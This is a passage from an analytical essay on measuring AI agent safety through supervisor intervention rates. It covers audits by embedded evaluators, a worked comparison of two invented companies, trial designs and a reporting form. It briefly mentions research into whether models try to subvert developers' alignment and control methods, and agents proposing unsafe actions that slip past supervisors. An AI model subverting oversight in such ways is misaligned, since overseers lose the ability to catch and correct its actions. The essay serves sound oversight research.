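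Definitions can also encourage or reduce selection. After some states stopped counting heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, doctors became less reluctant to treat high-risk patients, according to Leivaditis and colleagues. A company could similarly leave a few very difficult types of task out of its main rate and report them separately. But the list would have to be short and precise, because every exclusion gives the company another way to keep failures out of its main rate.

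Keeping the intervention rate out of bonuses and contracts weakens the motive for all four kinds of gaming, but it may also weaken the motive to improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post on two studies of report cards, notes that both patient selection and quality improvements appeared when the results were public. If the same holds for agents, a private rate would be more accurate but would do less to change behavior.

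One compromise is to tie rewards to the audited escaped-action rate and use the intervention rate only for staffing and investigation. Companies would still have a target, but they could not meet it by changing prompts or discouraging refusals. No company should pay individual supervisors according to how rarely they intervene. The American Society of Thoracic Surgeons similarly rates hospitals instead of individual surgeons, which Leivaditis and colleagues think reduces some side effects of public reporting.

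### Could the new inside assessors do the audits?

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside organisations access to unpublished information. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

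METR has already done something similar to an audit of a published figure. It had access to a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors working inside a developer should generally verify or disprove its specific claims. A published intervention rate is one claim they could check this way.

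The work would also be manageable. At five minutes each, the 5,800 reviews per deployment calculated earlier would take about 480 hours. That is two weeks of work for six people, and Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI has four months.

But none of the announced projects has this purpose. Apollo may come closest to examining the records an audit would need, because it is investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's alignment and control methods, including when the models are used inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. METR's first report under its new access at Anthropic was about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

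Assessors' independence matters as much as their access. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), signed by more than 100 people, says assessors should control what they publish and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to let assessors examine how they deploy and oversee their systems, which would cover an audit of interventions.

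An audit is limited when the audited company controls what is published. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose the redactions. An audit of interventions should need fewer redactions, because readers mainly need counts, error rates and definitions, which reveal little about how a model was built.

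The larger problem is that most agents work at companies other than their developer. An assessor inside Anthropic or OpenAI could audit how the developer's own staff supervise agents, but it might not be allowed to read a customer's logs and couldn't ask a hurried supervisor there what happened. An insurer or buyer who wants an audited rate for a particular deployment would need a contract that requires the company running it to give an auditor access.

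## A worked comparison and what a report should contain

Two invented companies, P and Q, use different agents to manage customer accounts. In the same month, each agent proposes 20,000 actions, and a supervisor approves or refuses every one before it runs. Both companies measure intervention as refusals divided by all proposed actions. The same program sorts the actions in both logs into reversible ones, such as editing a record that has a backup, and irreversible ones, such as sending a payment.

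| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | 18,000 | 8,000 |
| Reversible actions stopped | 360 (2%) | 240 (3%) |
| Irreversible actions | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Irreversible actions stopped | 100 (5%) | 960 (8%) |
| Crude intervention rate | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Rate with both types weighted equally | 3.5% | 5.5% |

Part of the gap between 2.3% and 6.0% arises because 60% of Q's actions are irreversible, compared with 10% of P's. Weighting reversible and irreversible actions equally narrows the gap, but Q has the higher rate for both types, so no choice of weights would put it below P. From these figures alone, a reader would conclude that P is safer, even after adjusting for case mix.

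An outside auditor then tests the supervisors by planting 200 unsafe actions of each type in each deployment. The counts above exclude these actions. P's supervisors catch 40 of the reversible actions and 50 of the irreversible ones, while Q's catch 120 and 160. Experts also pick out 1,000 real actions of each type that were acceptable and check how many the supervisors stopped. For each type, dividing $r-f$ by $c-f$ gives the unsafe-action rate, and multiplying that rate by $1-c$ gives the escaped-action rate.

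| | P, reversible | P, irreversible | Q, reversible | Q, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 2% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 20% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| False-stop rate | 1.5% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Unsafe-action rate | 2.7% | 13.0% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Escaped-action rate | 2.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

For P's irreversible actions, the unsafe-action rate is 3/23, or 13.0%. Supervisors miss three quarters of these unsafe actions, or 9.8% of all P's irreversible actions. The correction has to come before the weighting because supervisors catch different shares of the unsafe actions in the two types.

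With both types weighted equally, the unsafe-action rate is about 7.9% for P and 4.1% for Q, and the escaped-action rate is about 6.0% for P and 1.0% for Q. P is higher on both measures, although its intervention rate was lower than Q's. P's intervention rate was low because its supervisors missed at least three quarters of the unsafe actions.

An insurer would instead use each company's own mix of work, because that is the work it insures. On that basis, the escaped-action rate is 2.9% at P and 1.1% at Q, or about 585 and 211 actions a month. Q's agent proposes unsafe actions at a higher rate than P's, 4.6% compared with 3.7%, but only because it does more of the riskier work.

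### Testing the result

Sampling error alone leaves some doubt about whether P takes unsafe actions more often than Q. P's unsafe-action rate is 3.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 7.7 points if each action is treated as independent. The difference in escaped-action rates is more certain, at 5.0 points with an interval of 1.9 to 8.1 under the same assumption. If clustering within sessions cut the effective number of actions to a sixth of the actual number, that interval would widen to 0.2 to 9.8 points, which barely excludes zero.

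The false-stop rates could also be wrong in a way that a bigger sample would not fix. Experts choosing acceptable actions for the test may pick clear cases, while real requests to delete or pay are often doubtful, and supervisors refuse more of them. Suppose P's true false-stop rates are 1.9% for reversible actions and 4% for irreversible ones:

| Both types weighted equally | P, original estimate | P, higher false-stop rates | Q |
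|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-action rate | 7.9% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Escaped-action rate | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

P's agent now looks better than Q's, although P's log hasn't changed. A buyer that will supply its own supervisors therefore can't use these figures to choose between the agents. The conclusion about escaped actions still holds, but P's rate is now only twice Q's instead of six times.

Even that conclusion depends on the mix of work. Under the higher false-stop rates, P lets through fewer unsafe reversible actions than Q (0.4% against 0.7%) but more unsafe irreversible ones (3.6% against 1.3%). For a buyer whose work is 90% reversible, the two deployments would tie at about 0.75%. The insurer's comparison reverses, because P would have about 151 escaped actions a month against Q's 211. The claim that holds up best is only that an irreversible action is less likely to be unsafe and get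 through at Q than at P.

Only a further error would overturn that. P's false-stop rate for irreversible actions would have to be above about 4.6%, when its supervisors stop only 5% of those actions in total. Alternatively, the auditor might have planted actions that were too easy to spot. If Q's supervisors catch only 30% and 40%, half the measured rates, Q's escaped-action rate for irreversible actions rises to 8.1%, close to P's original 9.8%. Planting the same actions in both deployments makes it less likely that such an error affects only one of them.

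Experts could also check the false-stop rates by reading all 460 of P's refusals, which would take a few days. If the original estimates are right, about 65 of the 100 refusals of irreversible actions were justified, compared with only about 24 if the higher false-stop rates are right. For the 360 refusals of reversible actions, the figures are about 97 and 20. Unless the experts disagreed badly about what counts as unsafe, they could tell which estimates were closer.

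### Designs that need less adjustment

P and Q differ in their agents, supervisors and tasks, so an analyst has to separate the effects of these three factors afterwards. A company or regulator that can plan ahead may be able to hold some of the factors fixed.

If the agents in every deployment do the same reference tasks, the comparison doesn't need adjusting for case mix. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule decided which verdicts a clinician should review. The researchers chose the cheapest rule that met a reliability target, then tested it on separate cases.

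GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time when working alone, and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore needed 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

Reference tasks can also show the effect of supervision. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the model and task the same while varying the permissions and checkpoints, then asking whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. The main difficulty is building realistic tasks with known right answers, and replacing them when developers start to train on them. Even then, people behave differently in a test. When a rule sets the review rate, the rate shows how much staff time is needed, but not how carefully tired staff would review.

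When two agents are randomly assigned within one deployment, they have the same supervisors and permissions, and chance balances their tasks. The live trial in *Wink* split a coding assistant's traffic at Meta in half for 15 days and switched on automatic correction for one half. Engineers could not see the corrections, so knowing which version they had could not affect how often they stepped in. *Wink* warns, however, that other experiments running at the same time could have influenced some of its results.

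*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a similar blind trial that Google ran in September 2025. Developers received either the standard Gemini model or a version trained further for Google's engineering. They accepted blocks of code from the customised version 4.5% more often, but its code survived at a 16.8% higher rate. Recording only whether developers accepted the code would have missed most of the difference.

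The number of actions a trial needs depends heavily on the supervisors. Suppose P and Q each test both agents on irreversible actions, and the original estimates are right. P's supervisors would stop 5.0% of one agent's actions and 3.5% of the other's, so P would need about 2,800 actions per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 2,000 irreversible actions a month, the trial would take nearly three months. Q's supervisors would stop 13.0% and 8.0%, so Q would need only about 580 actions per agent, which it could collect in three days. Clustering would lengthen both trials.

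Random assignment gives the most reliable comparison of two agents, but the result applies only to the deployment tested. Supervisors may still catch one agent's mistakes more often than the other's, so the company also needs to test the catch rate for each agent separately.

**Reviewers exchanged between deployments.** P's supervisors could review a sample of Q's actions, and Q's supervisors a sample of P's. If each team keeps its usual catch and false-stop rates, they would stop these shares of irreversible actions:

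| | P's supervisors | Q's supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| P's agent | 5.0% | 13.0% |
| Q's agent | 3.5% | 8.0% |

Both teams stop P's agent more often than Q's, and Q's team stops both agents more often than P's team does. The original comparison of 5.0% with 8.0% couldn't show either difference because both the agent and the team varied. The exchange doesn't remove differences between tasks of the same type, so P's agent may still have had harder work.

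*ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly had five AI models supervise the same 87 agent runs, and measured how much damage each prevented, minus a penalty for its interruptions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 27.5, with the other three at least 6 points behind. GPT-6 Luna raised false alarms on 8 of the 25 runs that were going to succeed anyway. Only three of the ten pairs of supervisors differed significantly, so 87 runs were too few to rank them, even though all five supervised the same runs.

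Reviewers may differ in when they think they should intervene, as well as in how much they notice. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices tended to step in when a robot visibly stopped or made no progress. Experts gave it more time and stepped in when they judged its route inefficient. One expert admitted afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself. If one company has mostly novices and another mostly experts, swapping reviewers between them would reveal this difference, but comparing the companies' intervention rates would not.

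Exchanging reviewers is difficult because companies have to show customer records to outsiders and train them in unfamiliar work. Outside reviewers may also refuse a payment that local staff know is routine. If they review recordings, they can't see what the agent would have done if it had been stopped earlier, unless someone can replay the run from that point.

A company can follow one deployment over time with its settings fixed. This requires only its own logs and repeated seeded tests to check that its supervisors haven't changed, but the company must postpone updates, which may include safety improvements. Anthropic lets administrators set one permission mode for a whole organisation, and users who had fixed their own default kept it when auto mode became the standard. But users can still add their own permission rules. If the share of users with a rule for shell commands kept rising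 at its mid-2026 pace, it would grow by about 13 percentage points over a three-month series.

This design has no comparison group, so if the rate falls in December, the cause may be a quieter month or more practised supervisors. The design works best for detecting a sudden change, such as a jump in refusals the week after a model update, and worst for deciding which of two companies is safer.

### A short reporting form

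Health researchers have already worked out much of what such a report needs. Krumholz, Brindis and Brush (2006), in *Standards for Statistical Models Used for Public Reporting of Health Outcomes*, list seven attributes these models should have, including a clear definition of which patients count, a standard period for measuring outcomes, and disclosure of how well the risk adjustment performed. They also ask for risk factors to be measured before a fixed reference time and outcomes after it. For an agent, that time is when it receives the task, so nothing it does later can count towards the task's difficulty.

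Chatrath and colleagues produce a "deployment profile" for agents, which gives the reliability achieved, the amount of human review, the cost, and the assumptions under which the result holds. The form below covers only interventions. The right-hand column shows how P might complete it, with some further invented details.

| Field | What to state | P's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts, and how to treat repeats | A refusal before the action ran, at most one per action |
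| Exposure | The number of opportunities and the dates | 20,000 proposed actions in September, all needing approval |
| Permissions | What the agent can do, and any saved rules or automatic checker | Edits and deletes records, pays up to $500; no saved rules or checker |
| Reviewers | Number, experience and workload | Six account staff, about 150 requests each per working day |
| Catch and false-stop rates | Both rates for each type of action, and how the auditor measured them | 20% and 1.5% reversible, 25% and 2% irreversible; 200 planted and 1,000 acceptable actions of each type |
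| Case mix | Counts by type, and the sorting rule | 18,000 reversible and 2,000 irreversible, sorted by a shared program |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, clustering, and results under other plausible assumptions | Escaped-action rate 6.0% at an equal mix (2.9% to 9.1% if actions are independent); 2.0% if false-stop rates are 1.9% and 4% |
| Harms | What happened, who bore it, whether anyone could undo it, and how long the company looked | 11 customers wrongly paid or charged and 40 records restored from backup, within 30 days |

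A report needs a definition of an intervention that a stranger could apply. *WildOS* (2026), which tests a robot that searches for objects outdoors, gives a good example. The operator intervenes when the robot has got no closer to its goal for more than 60 seconds while staying within a 10-metre radius. The operator then moves it about 5 metres and hands control back. The paper treats a stop to prevent a collision separately, as a failed run. Another team could use the same rule and count the same events, which is seldom possible with a definition such as "the user stepped in".

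If software decides when to involve a human, the report has to describe that software. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, the June 2026 robotics survey, recommends that researchers report intervention figures alongside the specification of the detector that triggers interventions and the data used to calibrate it. A company whose agent asks for help below a certain confidence level should therefore report that level, the examples used to set it, and the model version. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a lower intervention rate reflects a better agent or a less cautious setting. Xu similarly recommends reporting deployment assumptions next to incident figures, with a record of the agent's steps for auditors to check.

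Companies will probably find the harms field the hardest to complete. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two public databases they used records how independently the agent was running, how many actions it had taken since a human was last involved, whether there was a checkpoint, whether the result could be undone, or who suffered the harm. A company can record all of these at the time with very little effort, but may be unable to reconstruct them a year later.

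### When to publish no comparison

Health agencies sometimes withhold figures they have already calculated. According to the *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026) from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public site doesn't show a hospital's death rate for a condition if the hospital had fewer than 25 eligible cases. CMS also withheld the 2024 results of a malnutrition measure because its specification was faulty, and results for two maternity measures because of problems with the submitted data.

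NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* warns that England's official hospital mortality indicator can't be used to compare trusts directly and that ranking them by it is "inappropriate". The Health and Social Care Information Centre's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2015) gave the same warning, but said that each trust could compare itself with the national baseline and that regulators could use the figure for investigations.

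A minimum of 25 cases would be far too low for agents, because at a 2% intervention rate, a month with 25 actions would typically include one intervention at most. A minimum of 25 interventions is more sensible and would require about 1,250 actions at the same rate. That is still a low minimum, because the true rate could plausibly be a third lower or 50% higher than the observed rate.

Nobody should publish a comparison of two deployments' safety if any of these conditions applies:

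- The deployments count different events or exposures, and the raw counts don't allow anyone to recalculate them on the same basis.
- Nobody has measured the catch and false-stop rates in both deployments, or one company has borrowed its rates from another customer.
- The catch rate is not clearly higher than the false-stop rate in either deployment, so the intervention rate carries almost no information about unsafe actions.
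- The deployments have few or no types of task in common.
- The software, default permissions or logging changed during the period in a way that affects the count, and the data can't be split at that date.
- A company that benefits from the result sorted the actions or chose the planted ones, and no outsider has checked a random sample.
- The order of the two deployments changes under assumptions that the evidence doesn't rule out.

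The last condition prevents anyone from ranking P's and Q's agents by their unsafe-action rates, at least until experts have read P's 460 refusals. It also rules out the insurer's comparison of total escaped actions. The companies could still publish their completed forms and report that Q let through a smaller share of unsafe irreversible actions under both sets of false-stop rates. Either company could publish its intervention rate for planning staff time, because that use requires no correction for what the supervisors missed.
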